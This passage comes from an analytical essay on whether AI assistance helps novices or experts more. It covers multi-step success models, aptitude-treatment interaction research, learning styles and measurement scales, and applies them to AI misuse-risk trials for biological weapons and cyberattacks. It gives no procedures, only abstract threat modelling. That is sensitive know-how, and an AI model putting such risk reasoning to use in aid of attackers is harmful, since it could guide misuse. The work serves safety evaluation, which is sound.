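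The same reasoning applies to a person with an AI assistant. Suppose a task has N steps, all of which must succeed, and a person succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of completing the task is p multiplied by itself N times, or pᴺ. Now let AI halve the failure rate at every step, so that p becomes (1 + p)/2:

gain = ((1 + p)/2)ᴺ − pᴺ

If AI raises a novice's success rate on each step from 50% to 75% and an expert's from 90% to 95%, the novice gains 25 percentage points per step and the expert 5. On a task that requires 12 such steps, the novice's success rate rises from 0.02% to 3.2% and the expert's from 28% to 54%.

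| Number of steps | Novice's gain (percentage points) | Expert's gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 25.4 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 20.6 | 18.3 |
| 6 | 16.2 | 20.4 |
| 12 | 3.1 | 25.8 |

The people and the help are the same in every row, so only the length of the task changes who gains more. The interaction term b₃ in the regression equation is negative for tasks of up to five steps and positive for tasks of six or more. A researcher who tested AI on short exercises could correctly find that novices gain more but be wrong to assume the same of a long project. The result also depends on measuring gain as a difference in probability. In proportional terms, the novice gains more at any length. On a 12-step task, the novice's chance of success rises about 130-fold, while the expert's roughly doubles.

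The number of steps matters because improving one step helps only if all the others succeed. With 12 steps, the chance that the other 11 succeed is 31% for the expert and 0.05% for the novice. The effect is even stronger when a person is weak at only one step. An expert who succeeds 95% of the time at 11 steps but only 10% of the time at the twelfth completes the task 6% of the time. If a model raises the twelfth step to 95%, the expert's chance of completing the task becomes 54%. For a novice who succeeds half the time at each of the other 11 steps, the same help raises that chance from 0.005% to 0.05%.

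### Changing the assumptions

All this assumes that the steps are independent, AI helps equally at each one, nobody gets a second attempt and everyone works alone. Changing these assumptions one at a time in the 12-step example gives very different results.

| Change to the model | Novice without → with AI | Expert without → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.02% → 3.2% (+3) | 28% → 54% (+26) |
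| Half the novices succeed at 90% per step, half at 10% | 14% → 27% (+13) | 28% → 54% (+26) |
| AI helps with only six steps | 0.02% → 0.3% (+0.3) | 28% → 39% (+11) |
| Everyone can try each step twice | 3% → 46% (+43) | 89% → 97% (+8) |
| AI does every step, succeeding 95% of the time | 0.02% → 54% (+54) | 28% → 54% (+26) |

Steps are not independent if people who are good at one tend to be good at the rest. In the second row, the average novice still succeeds at half the steps, but some novices are much better than others, and the group gains 13 points instead of 3. Nearly all of that gain goes to the better half, who are as skilled as the experts, so a trial could record a sizeable gain for "novices" even though the less skilled ones gained little.

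AI rarely helps equally at every step. The October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that general-purpose AI helps more at some stages of weapons development than at others, and Chan and colleagues find that it mainly affects digital work. If AI helps with only half of the steps, experts and novices both gain less, but novices lose almost all of their gain because they still have to succeed at the other six steps unaided.

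AI can also help one person more than another on the same step. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) models workers who hand a task to a machine only when the machine does it better than they do. Suppose AI can take over six of the 12 steps. If it succeeds at each 85% of the time, the novice uses it and gains 0.6 points, while the expert does better alone and gains nothing. If it succeeds 95% of the time, the novice gains 1.1 points and the expert 11. Benzell and Myers prove that in a model with two tasks, the gap between workers can likewise narrow and then widen as the machine improves.

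They also show that the order depends on how skills are correlated across people. If the people with the highest output are weak at the task AI performs, they will use it first, and the gap will widen from the start. This may help explain why experiments have had different results. Of the ten AI experiments that Benzell and Myers list, AI narrowed the gap in seven, including one with consultants, and widened it in three, including one with entrepreneurs.

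Steps may also affect one another. In Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation*, a worker has a fixed amount of time, so handing some tasks to a machine leaves more time for the rest, which raises their quality. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) argue that letting AI do a whole run of adjacent steps can be cheapest, even if a human would do some of them better. Such runs leave fewer steps that depend on the person's skill, and none if AI does all 12. If AI did nine of the 12 steps with 95% reliability and halved failures on the other three, the novice would gain 26.6 points, slightly more than the expert's 25.8.

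Of the factors in the table, second attempts have the largest effect. With one extra try at each step, the novice gains more than the expert, because retrying makes up for the novice's low reliability, while the expert has few failures left to fix. But a person must notice that a step failed before repeating it, so the earlier argument about checking applies here too. A novice who discovers a failure only at the end has to start again, and then gains more than the expert only if both can attempt the whole task at least six times. Time, money or materials may run out before that.

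Groups can divide the work. A specialist who succeeds 90% of the time at six steps and 50% of the time at the other six has a 0.8% chance of completing all of them alone, which AI help raises to 13%. Two specialists with complementary skills have a 28% chance, which AI raises to 54%. The organised group gains more percentage points, in line with Chan and colleagues' view that such groups can pool skills and turn information into practical capacity. The lone specialist gains more in proportion, because AI partly makes up for the missing colleague's skills.

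In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) worked with the risk-management organisation SaferAI to model nine kinds of computer attack, by attackers ranging from amateurs to leading state institutions. For each kind, they estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance that all the steps succeed and the damage. They found no consistent tendency for AI to help weak or strong attackers more. They estimated that the AI available in 2025 increased expected harm most for amateur phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving access) and reduced it for espionage by the most capable attackers, partly because the estimates included friction that AI tools would cause in those attackers' work.

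That fall resembles expertise reversal but is weak evidence for it. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models, and language models prompted to act as experts supplied the other estimates. Part of the fall came from how these simulated experts stated their uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Why expert uplift could come first

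A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum expects experts to benefit from new models before novices do, and calls expert uplift a "leading indicator". The writer is most concerned about people who know something of the field but lack specific knowledge, equipment or a way past a difficult procedure.

The many-step model supports the claim about timing. To have an even chance of completing 12 steps, a person must succeed at each about 94% of the time. To bring them to that rate, AI would have to prevent 44% of the expert's failures and 89% of the novice's. If models improve gradually and prevent the same share of each one's failures, the expert reaches an even chance first, however long the task is.

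This argument holds even if experts gain no more than novices, as long as they start closer to the dangerous level of success. It matters only when experts fall short of that level without AI. If a 25% chance of success is already dangerous, the expert in the example passes that level unaided, so the danger existed before the model and a trial of experts would give no early warning. The argument is therefore strongest for tasks at which specialists still usually fail. Developers have begun to test trained biologists with AI, mostly on written plans, but a gain there would settle the question only if it carried over to practical work.

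### Little left to gain

Experts may have little room to improve on familiar tasks, as the expertise reversal research suggests and the row with second attempts shows, but they have more on hard problems. The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of specialised questions about laboratory troubleshooting. Chan and colleagues report that virologists answered 22.1% correctly within their own areas of expertise, while the leading AI model answered 43.8%. Chan and colleagues caution that a score on such questions does not show that anyone can complete an experiment, but the result is evidence that specialists do not already know everything a model could tell them.

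Experts can also attempt more ambitious tasks. GovAI uses the phrase "raise the ceiling" for this effect. A test on a procedure experts have already mastered would miss this gain.

### The number of experts

Even if AI helps each expert more, the experts' total gain may be smaller because there are so few of them. Suppose each of the forum commenter's 300 murderous novices and 0.2 murderous experts attempted the 12-step task once. With AI, expected successes would rise from 0.07 to 9.5 among novices and from 0.06 to 0.11 among experts. AI would add about 180 times as many expected successes among novices as among experts, even though each expert's chance of success would rise by eight times as many percentage points as each novice's. If AI removed only a tenth of novices' failures at each step and half of experts', it would still add three times as many expected successes among novices.

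In this example, the result changes once the task has at least 32 steps, and experts then account for more of the added successes. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, reach a similar conclusion with a more general model of the steps from intent to a biological event. They assume that many actors have little power and a few have a great deal, and that the chance of passing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. The perpetrator is then likely to be a powerful actor, even though there are far more weak ones. When fewer steps are necessary, weak actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

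Sandberg and Nelson find that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest one mainly limits an actor. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) argues that for a novel agent capable of global catastrophe, one late stage of development is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier stages, and that AI does not make it easier. If he is right, only highly resourced groups can complete the work, and AI help with the earlier stages matters only to them. Montague also credits Sandberg and Nelson with the view that weak actors pose most of the danger, but their abstract supports this only for short chains of steps.

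The forum essay *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* takes the opposite view. It attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits and expects most future risk to come from the many people and groups who would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. Jia and colleagues similarly argue that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. So the dispute is largely about whether the tasks that matter are short and ordinary or long with at least one very hard step.

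### Models that supply judgment

A better model can make an expert's judgment less valuable. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that misled participants in the 2025 trial, and handle poor questions better. With such models, novices lose less by being unable to write a good question or spot a wrong answer.

Suppose a model is wrong at 30% of the steps in a 12-step task, and that an expert catches and corrects two-thirds of the errors while a novice catches none. The expert gets 90% of the steps right and completes the task 28% of the time, while the novice gets 70% right and completes it 1.4% of the time. If the model's error rate falls to 3%, their chances of completing the task rise to 89% and 69%, a gain of 60 percentage points for the expert and 68 for the novice. Checking remains useful as long as models make mistakes,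 but experts' advantage with one generation of models may shrink with the next.

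## The case that such patterns do not carry over to new settings

The cases for novices and for experts both assume that a pattern seen in some experiments will appear in others. Cronbach had asked psychologists to look for such patterns in 1957, but almost two decades later he doubted that they hold up well outside the setting where they were found. He and Richard Snow, an educational psychologist at Stanford University, reviewed the research for their 1977 handbook, *Aptitudes and Instructional Methods*. Snow reported their conclusions in *Research on Aptitudes* (1976), while the handbook was in press. They had no doubt that aptitude-treatment interactions exist. Some of the findings were plausible and some had been replicated, but few were well understood and none was ready for use in teaching.

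The most regular pattern involved general mental ability. Able pupils usually learn more than others, and their advantage tends to be larger when a lesson leaves more of the work to the learner than when it sets out every step. The expertise reversal effect has the same form, with prior knowledge in place of ability. Snow still treated the ability pattern as a hypothesis. Tests of general ability draw on reasoning, acquired knowledge and the ability to picture objects in space, so a researcher who finds the pattern can't easily tell which of these produced it.

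Snow partly blamed the poor record on the usual short experiments with a few controlled variables. Such experiments have neither the realism of long studies in schools nor the precision of laboratory work, and their results often conflicted. He and Cronbach recommended testing the few most plausible hypotheses in large, long studies in real schools. They also wanted better methods for describing complicated relationships, less reliance on significance tests, and laboratory work on the mental processes behind aptitude tests and learning tasks.

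### Interactions that depend on further conditions

In a second address to the American Psychological Association, published in 1975 as "Beyond the Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology", Cronbach argued that an interaction between aptitude and treatment may itself depend on a third condition, such as the teacher or the subject, and that its influence may depend on a fourth. He compared the search for interactions to entering an endless hall of mirrors.

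One of his examples was the work of the psychologist George Domino, which at first looked like a success for the programme of 1957. Domino used two scales from a personality questionnaire, one measuring how far students achieve by working independently and the other how far they achieve by meeting other people's requirements. In a 1968 study he interviewed the instructors of every course the students had taken and classified each course as encouraging independence or conformity. Students who scored high on independence and low on conformity got better grades in courses that encouraged independence, and students with the opposite profile got better grades in courses that encouraged conformity.

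Domino then tested the pattern experimentally. A single instructor taught four sections of an introductory psychology course, two in a structured style that emphasised conformity and two in a style that emphasised independence. Domino selected students with opposite profiles and divided each group at random between the styles. Each group again did better under the style that matched its profile.

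Later studies made this result harder to interpret. F. J. Dowaliby and H. Schumer found in 1973 that, at a junior college, anxious students learned more when the teacher did most of the talking, and less anxious students learned more when the class took part. Domino replicated the finding in an English course. Snow asked whether "structured", "conforming" and "teacher-centred" teaching were the same treatment, whether independence, conformity and anxiety were aspects of one trait, and whether any of these findings held below college level.

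Penelope Peterson studied part of this in 1976. One teacher taught four high-school classes a two-week unit on alienation, and Peterson varied the amounts of structure and participation separately. The interactions she found roughly matched Domino's but did not fit Dowaliby and Schumer's explanation well. Snow concluded that his and Cronbach's hypothesis, that confident students need freedom and anxious ones need structure, was too simple.

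The regression equation shows why this is a problem. Suppose z stands for some condition of the setting, and equals 0 in one place and 1 in another. The gain from help becomes:

gain = b₁ + b₃ · aptitude + b₄ · z + b₅ · (aptitude × z)

The slope that determines who gains more is now b₃ + b₅ · z, so it can change sign when z changes. Suppose b₁ = 25, b₃ = −2, b₄ = −24 and b₅ = 3.5. Where z is 0, the gain is 25 − 2 · aptitude, as in the earlier example of levelling, so the novice gains 21 points and the expert 9. Where z is 1, the gain is 1 + 1.5 · aptitude, as in the example of amplifying, so the novice gains 4 points and the expert 13. Two researchers, one in each place, would correctly report opposite results. Pooling equal numbers of people from the two places would give average gains of 12.5 points for novices and 11 for experts, which looks like almost no interaction.

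Researchers can look for conditions that alter the difference between novices' and experts' gains, but the sample they need grows quickly. The standard error is about 2/√N for an average gain, 4/√N for the difference between novices' and experts' gains, and 8/√N for the change in that difference from one setting to another. Each further condition doubles the error, so a study needs four times as many people to keep the same precision. A trial with 256 people can estimate the difference in gains with a standard error of 0.25. Estimating how one condition alters that difference with the same precision takes 1,024 people, and two conditions take 4,096.

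Researchers cannot always guess which condition matters. Cronbach also cited E. S. Vesell, who found in 1967 that softwood bedding made the livers of mice and rats produce more of the enzymes that break down drugs. Two laboratories could therefore see different responses to the same dose in the same kind of animal because they used different bedding.

### Findings that lose force with time

Cronbach also argued that "generalizations decay", in a passage quoted in *Why Bother with Experiments?* (Hogarth, 1985). He thought a conclusion that describes a situation well at one time explains less later and is eventually true only of the past. He borrowed the idea of a half-life from physics. Statements about atoms stay accurate for a long time because little from outside disturbs the processes they describe. Social behaviour is rarely so isolated, and the more open a system is to outside influences,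 the sooner a finding about it goes out of date.

Cronbach therefore advised researchers to stop making generalisation their main aim. He said they should describe and interpret an effect afresh in each setting, recording uncontrolled conditions, the characteristics of the people and events during the study, as well as the variables of interest. They would draw general conclusions late and take exceptions as seriously as the rule.

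Hogarth, who studied decision making at the University of Chicago, accepted most of this but thought that researchers should attempt generalisations from the start, as working hypotheses. For example, "a struck match lights if there is oxygen" is a better hypothesis than "matches light" and a more useful one than "it depends". Hogarth's position seems stronger, since an investigator who starts without a hypothesis has no way to choose which of countless uncontrolled conditions to record. But his approach works only if researchers can eventually identify the conditions that matter, and in Domino's case they had not.

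The joint discipline that Cronbach wanted in 1957 never formed, so some interactions may also lack replications because few researchers tried to replicate them. Flis (2018) mapped the terms in the titles and abstracts of psychology articles from 1950 to 1999 and found that experimental psychology remained in a separate cluster from educational, social and clinical psychology throughout.

### Learning styles

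The best-known later claim about matching instruction to people is that pupils have learning styles. In its most common version, a "visual learner" does best with pictures and a "verbal learner" with words. In 2004, Frank Coffield and colleagues described 71 schemes for classifying learners. One company sold learning-style tests for about $5 per student and a basic certification course for $1,225.

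Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008) set out in *Learning Styles* what evidence would justify learning-styles products. Researchers must divide students by style, randomly assign the members of each group to different teaching methods, and give everyone the same final test. The method that works best for one group must differ from the method that works best for another. Cronbach set the same condition, called a disordinal interaction, for using a test to choose between treatments.

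Pashler and colleagues found plenty of evidence that people have preferences about how they receive information. But very few studies could test whether teaching to those preferences helps, and several of the ones that could contradicted the idea. In one of these, Laura Massa and Richard Mayer compared people who prefer words with people who prefer pictures and concluded, according to Wilson Quarterly (2010), that their results did not support teaching the two groups differently. Pashler and colleagues also warned that many ways of matching teaching to preferences were untested, so researchers could not call all of them false.

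Later evidence is slightly less one-sided but no more useful to teachers. In 2009, David Cook and colleagues found no interaction in a randomised trial of a different style distinction. In 2024, Virginia Clinton-Lisell and Christine Litzinger pooled the available studies and found that students did about 0.3 standard deviations better on average when the teaching matched their supposed style, but only about a quarter of the outcome measures showed the crossover.

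Matching instruction to learning style can show an average benefit even when one format is best for everyone. Suppose pictures help visual learners by 0.8 standard deviations and verbal learners by 0.2, compared with words. Matched visual learners then score 0.8 higher than mismatched ones, while matched verbal learners score 0.2 lower. If the groups are equal in size, matching has an average benefit of 0.3, yet everyone should get pictures.

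Poor measurement may also be hiding an interaction. Coffield and colleagues judged most of the tests unreliable, and a 2009 survey of 92 learning-styles researchers found that reliability was among their main concerns. An unreliable test can put the same pupil in different groups on different days, which mixes the groups and would shrink any interaction that exists.

Research on learning styles gives the sceptic only limited support. Cronbach argued that real interactions change from place to place, but researchers have struggled to show that learning styles produce a useful interaction at all. The episode mainly shows that a claim about who benefits from what can be intuitive, popular and profitable for decades without the experimental result needed to support it.

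### Prior knowledge as an aptitude

Researchers who study expertise reversal can reply, in line with Kalyuga's 2007 review, that all these failures concern styles and personality, which are vaguer aptitudes than prior knowledge. Pashler and colleagues concede much of this. They call it undeniable that the best teaching method differs between people in some respects. They also say that a student's prior knowledge is bound to affect which activities suit them, and cite McNamara's biology texts as an example.

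There are good reasons for the difference. A researcher can measure knowledge with a short test of the subject, but has to infer independence or anxiety from how people describe themselves. Cognitive load theory also explains why knowledge should matter, and so predicts the direction of the interaction. Most importantly, an experimenter can change a person's knowledge, as Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller did with their apprentices. An experimenter can even choose at random who becomes an "expert", as in the experiment with 93 students, but cannot randomly assign students to be visual learners.

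Some experiments on prior knowledge, including the one with notes on *Othello*, also meet the crossover criterion. The average effects in the 2025 meta-analysis meet it too.

But choosing a better aptitude to study does not by itself make results carry over to new settings. The reversal in Lee's chemistry software disappeared when the task got harder, animation helped beginners learning about a pump but hindered those learning about graphs, and the effect in the meta-analysis varied with the subject and the level of education. Cronbach had further conditions like these in mind.

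An effect can be negative on average across many studies and still be positive in many settings. Suppose the true effect of high support on more knowledgeable learners is normally distributed across settings, with a mean of −0.428 (the meta-analysis average) and a standard deviation of 0.5 (an invented figure). High support would still help these learners in about one setting in five. A teacher would do well to follow the average. Someone who needs to know about one particular setting, and for whom a mistake would have serious consequences, has less reason to rely on it.

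The reply therefore succeeds against the broadest form of scepticism. Prior knowledge, unlike any learning style, gives a reasonable first guess about who will gain from instructional guidance. That guess may not extend to AI assistance, because an AI model differs from a worked example in more ways than one classroom differs from another.

### One model, one task, one group of people

On the sceptical view, neither novices nor experts generally gain more from AI. A trial shows who gained more from one model, on one task, among one group of people, and changing any of these can change who gains more. AI narrowed the gap between workers in some of the experiments that Benzell and Myers list and widened it in others, which fits this view. In the example of a task with many steps, changing only the number of steps reversed which group gained more.

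A study with many participants can still mislead if it samples too few tasks or conditions. Hammond (1978), in *Psychology's Scientific Revolution*, defended the psychologist Egon Brunswik's view that experimenters should sample the conditions of a task as carefully as they sample people. He criticized studies such as one in which 118 participants rated a single person, because it showed how people in general judged that person but little about how they judge others. AI trials can have the same weakness. Active Site's trial was large for a laboratory study, but everyone in it worked on one set of tasks during one eight-week period.

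In an abstract that appears in the blog post *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences*, Tal Yarkoni argues that psychology's usual statistical tests support much narrower conclusions than researchers draw from them. Suppose the true difference between experts' and novices' gains varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.3. A trial that gives 600 people one task then estimates the average difference across tasks with a standard error of √(16/600 + 0.3²), or about 0.34. Recruiting 6,000 people reduces the error only to 0.30, because the trial still covers one task. Spreading the original 600 people over ten tasks reduces it to 0.19.

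The same reasoning applies to models, with the added difficulty that researchers can't sample models that don't exist yet. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, uses "temporal validity" to mean whether a finding still holds when someone wants to apply it. He argues that the decay of findings can be a large source of error when the thing under study changes fast. His subject was the internet's role in politics, but AI models are an even clearer case, since a company may replace a model before researchers have finished analysing a trial of it.

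Cronbach's remedy, studying each setting afresh, is harder to apply to misuse than to schools. A teacher can see that a method isn't working and change it, but nobody can watch a series of real attempts to build a weapon and adjust the safeguards afterwards. A developer has to choose its safeguards before it releases a model, so it must generalise from some trial, and Hogarth's working hypotheses are more useful to it than a refusal to generalise. It can at least use a hypothesis with stated conditions, such as that experts gain more as a task gets longer, to work out which new trial would be most likely to reverse the last result.

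The sceptic's warning against generalising matters most when a trial finds no effect. A developer that saw no gain among novices using one model would learn little about experts using the same model, and perhaps not much more about novices using the next one.

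## How the measure of gain decides who gains more

A single trial can support opposite answers about who gains more from AI, depending on how researchers measure the gain. Suppose AI access raises novices' success rate on a task from 2% to 10% and experts' from 40% to 60%. Experts gain more in percentage points (20 versus 8), but novices gain more proportionally, because their success rate rises fivefold while experts' rises by half.

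| Measure | Novices (2% → 10%) | Experts (40% → 60%) | Who gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in percentage points | 8 | 20 | Experts |
| Ratio of success rates | 5 | 1.5 | Novices |
| Odds ratio | 5.4 | 2.25 | Novices |
| Share of failures prevented | 8% | 33% | Experts |

The odds of success are the number of successes for each failure. Novices' odds rise from 2/98 to 10/90, a factor of 5.4, while experts' odds rise from 40/60 to 60/40, a factor of 2.25. The result is amplifying in percentage points, since the gap between the groups widens from 38 points to 50, but levelling in relative terms, since experts go from being 20 times as likely as novices to succeed to being six times as likely.

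This kind of disagreement is normal. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, a guide for medical researchers, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) point out that two factors that both affect an outcome must interact on some scale. For instance, if AI added 8 points to both groups' success rates, novices would become five times as likely to succeed and experts only 1.2 times as likely. On its own, then, the finding that novices and experts gain different amounts shows little more than that expertise and AI both affect the outcome.

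Reports of real trials can also mix scales. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* gives as its headline result that novices with AI were 4.16 times "more accurate" than novices with only the internet. This figure appears to be an odds ratio, because the confidence interval printed with it is for one. The adjusted success rate was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with AI, which is about 3.4 times as high, or 12 percentage points higher.

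### Interactions that rescaling can remove

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained why some interactions depend on the measurement scale. Recall only indicates how much information remains in memory, and researchers rarely know the curve that relates the two. Loftus imagined a memory experiment in which recall falls faster over time in one condition than in another, from which a researcher would probably conclude that people forget faster in that condition. He drew four possible curves, in all of which more information meant better recall. With two of them the conclusion held, with one the rates of forgetting were equal, and with one people forgot more slowly in that condition.

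Researchers who want to know how much AI adds to a person's capability face the same problem. Suppose the success rate follows an S-shaped logistic curve as capability rises, so that equal additions to capability multiply the odds of success by the same factor. An AI model that multiplied everyone's odds by 5.4 would take novices from 2% to 10%, a gain of 8 points, and experts from 40% to 78%, a gain of 38 points, although it had added the same capability to both groups. On this assumption, experts who rise from 40% to only 60% have gained less capability than the novices.

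An interaction is removable if some rescaling that keeps all the scores in the same order makes the gains equal. In the example, raising each success rate to the power 0.59 gives both groups a gain of about 0.16. This scale has no practical meaning. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, warn against scales that are hard to interpret, even if they simplify the results. But the rescaling shows that the order of the four success rates does not determine which group gained more.

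An order-preserving rescaling can stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. The novices' gain covers the range from 2% to 10% and the experts' covers 40% to 60%, so stretching the lower range favours the novices and stretching the upper one favours the experts. No rescaling can change the answer in two situations:

- **One group gains and the other loses.** If AI lowered experts from 40% to 35%, they would be worse off on any scale.
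- **One group's gain covers the whole of the other's.** If AI took novices from 2% to 70% and experts from 40% to 60%, novices would gain more on any scale, because their gain includes the entire range from 40% to 60%.

Experts normally start ahead, so they can gain more on every scale only if AI does not help novices at all. Novices gain more on every scale if they improve enough to catch up with or overtake the experts, or if they improve and the experts do not. Kalyuga's full reversals therefore hold on any scale. The result of the pump simulation, in which both groups gained and the knowledgeable students stayed ahead, might depend on the scale.

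Smith and Sechrest are right that a significant ordinal interaction is as dependable as a crossing one in the sense that chance is equally unlikely to have produced either. But an interaction that is significant on one scale may be absent on another. In a simulation of 1,000 observations in the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), an interaction was significant on the original scale but disappeared when the outcome was replaced by its logarithm.

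Psychologists have largely overlooked the problem. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, found 66 significant interactions in one year of articles from *Psychology and Aging* and classed only four as impossible to remove. They also gave a questionnaire to 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, of whom only four recognised a removable interaction.

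Researchers can avoid some of the difficulty by giving both groups the same starting success rate, which Wagenmakers and colleagues call matching. For example, they could give novices more time than experts, so that 20% of each group succeed without AI. If AI then raised the success rate to 40% for novices and 50% for experts, experts would have gained more on every scale. But this would answer a slightly different question, because the two groups would no longer be working under the same conditions.

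### When nearly everyone fails or succeeds

Task difficulty can also determine who gains more in percentage points. Suppose a harder version of the task divides everyone's odds of success by 50 and an easier version multiplies them by 50. In both versions, AI multiplies novices' odds by 5.4 and experts' by 2.25.

| Version of the task | Novices without → with AI | Experts without → with AI |
|---|---|---|
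| Harder | 0.04% → 0.2% (+0.2 points) | 1.3% → 2.9% (+1.6 points) |
| Original | 2% → 10% (+8 points) | 40% → 60% (+20 points) |
| Easier | 51% → 85% (+34 points) | 97% → 99% (+1.6 points) |

On the easier version, experts have almost no room to improve, so novices appear to gain more (a ceiling effect). On the harder version, nearly everyone fails, so both groups' gains almost vanish (a floor effect).

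A trial gives little information about either group when almost everyone fails. If 100 novices tried the harder version with AI and 100 without it, there would be a 77% chance that none of the 200 succeeded, even though AI had made success about five times as likely. Zero successes in 100 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. With the same numbers of experts, there would be on average about one success without AI and three with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

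A floor effect can also make it look as if only experts benefit. If no novice succeeds with or without AI while experts improve from 40% to 60%, experts seem to gain more on every scale. But that conclusion depends on the novices' true gain being exactly zero. Wagenmakers and colleagues advise against inferring a zero gain from very low scores, because tests detect small differences poorly when scores are near the extremes.

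Floors and ceilings can hide harm as well as benefit. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) audits a benchmark that compares AI agents with and without files of instructions. In 823 of the 1,421 comparisons, every run without the instructions failed, so the comparison could not show harm. In 259 others, every run without them succeeded, so the comparison could not show a benefit, and one failure in three runs with them counted as a 33-point loss. A later batch of runs used stronger models, which succeeded more often without the instructions (31.7% versus 26.7% of the time) and gained less from them on average (17.0 points versus 22.0). They also had more comparisons at the ceiling, which may explain part of the smaller gain.

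The same could happen with human experts. If they nearly always succeed unaided, a trial can show only that AI makes no difference to them or makes them perform worse, and a few careless mistakes could look like expertise reversal.

### Counting the extra successes

The right scale depends on the purpose. Wagenmakers and colleagues have no objection to interactions in the observed scores themselves, such as a finding that older people forget more words over a week than younger people. They object only when researchers draw conclusions about an underlying process from such scores. For a judgment of risk, the success rate matters in itself, because it determines how many attacks succeed:

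expected extra successes = number of people who try × gain in percentage points ÷ 100

If 1,000 novices and 10 experts each attempt the task once, AI adds 80 successes among the novices (1,000 × 0.08) and 2 among the experts (10 × 0.20). AI would add more successes among the experts only if there were over 400 of them.

The ratio alone doesn't determine which group adds more successes. If AI raised the novices' success rate from 0.01% to 0.05%, they would still be five times as likely to succeed, but the 1,000 novices together would add only 0.4 expected successes, fewer than the 10 experts would add.

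Epidemiologists use differences for the same reason. VanderWeele and Knol cite data in which asbestos exposure raised the risk of lung cancer from 0.11% to 0.67% among non-smokers and from 0.95% to 4.5% among smokers. Removing asbestos would prevent about 36 cases per 1,000 smokers and only about 6 per 1,000 non-smokers, so VanderWeele and Knol would remove it from smokers' homes first, even though exposure raised the risk sixfold for non-smokers and less than fivefold for smokers.

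### What the count leaves out

The calculation assumes that the same people would try with or without AI. If AI draws in people who would not otherwise have tried, all their successes count as added, not just the gain in their success rate. An extra 500 novices who succeed 10% of the time would add 50 successes to the 80. Newcomers may be less capable or less determined than the people already trying. If they succeeded only 4% of the time, they would add 20.

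*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the harm that AI adds through computer attacks by multiplying the number of extra attempts by their success rate and by the harm from each success. It assumes that AI attracts less skilled attackers to the best-defended targets and that most of them fail, so their success rate is lower than that of existing attackers. It may underestimate the number of attempts, because a person running autonomous AI agents could launch far more attacks than someone working at human speed.

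The count also treats every success as equally harmful. If an expert's success did 40 times as much damage as a novice's, the 2 extra successes among experts would do as much damage as the 80 among novices. AI could also help an expert who would have succeeded anyway do more damage, which a comparison of success rates would miss.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked example of how a developer could argue that its model is safe, estimates risk by multiplying the expected number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success. The chance of success depends on how much time people invest. But the estimate assumes that the number of attempts stays fixed, so it leaves out newcomers. The paper presents this as a simplification that a developer can offset with cautious estimates.

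Such estimates are difficult. The human experts Murray and colleagues consulted disagreed much more about AI's effect on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about its effect on the chances of success. Trials measure success rates, so they improve the part of the calculation on which experts already agree most.

The expected number of successes can also be the wrong measure when a single success would be catastrophic, because the chance of at least one success then matters more. With 10 experts who each succeed 40% of the time, that chance is already over 99%, and raising their success rate to 60% barely changes it. The expected number approximates this chance well only when it is well below one. In the example, about 20 novices and 4 experts would succeed without AI, which might be realistic for online fraud but not for biological weapons.

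### Reporting the rates along with the gains

Although differences are better for counting successes, ratios may be better for applying a result to a new setting. VanderWeele and Knol describe a study of 125 meta-analyses in which effects varied noticeably between trials in 59 cases when measured as risk differences and in 44 when measured as odds ratios. They caution that this gap could arise partly because tests on odds ratios are less sensitive. In theory, ratios also suit tasks in which every step must succeed. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on how developmental disorders emerge, notes that a process with sequential stages implies a multiplicative scale.

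The choice of measure can greatly change a prediction. Suppose a developer finds in a trial that assistance raises novices' success rate from 2% to 10%, an odds ratio of 5.4. The developer wants to predict the effect on a harder task, at which 0.1% of novices succeed unaided. If the odds ratio carries over, their success rate will rise to 0.54%, or about 4 extra successes in 1,000 attempts. If the developer instead assumes another gain of 8 points, it will predict 80 extra successes. The odds ratio is the more plausible guide here, but the developer needs an estimate of the unaided success rate to use it.

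VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting interactions on both the ratio and difference scales, with confidence intervals, and preferably the actual risk in each group. Researchers seldom do this. In a 2009 review by Knol and colleagues, 61% of 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals examined interactions or differences between groups, but only one reported a measure on the difference scale. VanderWeele and Knol think this is probably because standard software reports the ratio measure automatically.

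The most important results to report from an AI trial are the four success rates, for novices and experts with and without AI. A reader who knows that novices went from 2% to 10% and experts from 40% to 60% can calculate every measure in this section. The odds ratios alone, 5.4 and 2.25, don't show whether experts gained 12 percentage points more than novices, as on the original task, or 33 points less, as on the easier one.

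## Whether help with work follows the same rule as help with learning

The expertise reversal experiments differ from most AI trials in two ways. Education researchers usually teach people with or without guidance and then test what they can do alone, while researchers studying AI at work usually score what people produce with the model still available. Learners in the experiments also have to use the materials they are given, whereas workers can close the chat window. Both differences make harm to experts less likely than the classroom results suggest, but don't rule it out.

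### Performance with and without the help

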